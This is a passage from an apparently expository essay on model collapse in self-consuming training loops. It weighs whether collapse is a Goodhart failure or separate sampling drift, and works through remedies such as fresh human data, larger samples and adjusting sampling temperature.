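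Other accounts start from randomness. *Model Collapse in the Self-Consuming Chain of Diffusion Finetuning* likens collapse to genetic drift and notes that geneticists have extended the drift model to include selection and mutation. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* describes recursive training as a random walk in which the sample size determines the size of the steps, and the estimation method determines their direction and any bias. Gilestro similarly separates drift from a bias with a measurable direction.

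One could combine these ideas and propose a fifth kind of Goodhart effect, in which the model being trained also produces the data for the next proxy. This would explain why small errors accumulate, which none of the four existing kinds explains by itself. It would also draw attention to the whole loop, since each round of training can look successful on its own data.

But performative feedback is too broad to define a kind of failure. The bank's stable model makes correct forecasts, even though it raises the default rate, and a language model that receives enough fresh human data can move closer to human language. The causal kind already covers side effects of a decision-maker's own actions, as in the windmill example. Only the accumulation of sampling noise remains unexplained, and the copyist example shows that this requires no proxy.

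Manheim and Garrabrant count evolutionary selection as selection pressure because the states selected in one generation shape the next. Drift also occurs over successive generations, but without selection, so it makes more sense to put it in a separate category than to broaden Goodhart's law to include it. Performative prediction can then describe the feedback, whatever kind of error enters it.

### What each verdict implies for remedies

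If model collapse is entirely a Goodhart failure, developers should look for a better proxy or optimize the current one less. They could test each model on human text kept out of training, stop retraining when the score gets worse, and keep each new model close to its predecessor. Keeping models close would slow drift, as in the example where each model moved only a tenth of the way. But the loss of hail would barely change an average score on human text, and developers who relied only on the Goodhart diagnosis could overlook the benefit of larger samples.

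If model collapse is a separate statistical process, the priorities are larger samples, old data and more human examples of rare cases. Gilestro's simulations suggest that the choice of human examples matters a great deal. He divided 1,000 items into ten topics and kept the amount of human data fixed. About half of a topic's rare items survived when all the human data covered that topic, but only 7 percent survived when the data was spread over all ten. These remedies would not be enough if every round were also biased towards the same outputs, because larger samples would reproduce the bias and old data would only dilute it.

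The third verdict, which the arguments support best, is that drift is a separate process, but selection can cause a Goodhart failure if it relies on an imperfect proxy. Developers should therefore measure the two effects separately before they choose a remedy.

For example, suppose the variance in a Gaussian loop halves in about 63 rounds with 1,000 examples per round, and in about 68 rounds with 10,000. If drift alone caused the narrowing, halving would take ten times as long with the larger sample, so almost all the narrowing must come from a bias. A bias that multiplies the variance by 0.99 each round would produce these figures. The developer should then change the output settings or the selection rule instead of paying for more samples. If the bias comes from the network itself, changing the network or its training may be the only direct fix.

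Fresh human data help whichever of the three verdicts is right, because they can restore lost cases and tie the corpus to human language again. The amount needed depends on bias as well as drift. In Gilestro's simulation of pure drift, about ten human examples in a training set of 200, or 5 percent, preserved 95 percent of the original variety. The image generator that favoured common outputs needed about 10 percent human data to keep all thirty kinds of image, a difference Gilestro attributes to its bias.

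Selection can also make a case so rare that drift then eliminates it. Suppose a loop uses 10,000 examples of pets per round, and 2 percent are snakes. Drift alone would almost never remove these roughly 200 examples within ten rounds. But ten rounds at a temperature of 0.9 would reduce the snakes' share to about one in 12,000, even without drift. The next training set would then have about a 43 percent chance of containing no snakes. If it contains none and the learner copies its frequencies exactly, returning the temperature to 1 will not bring snakes back.
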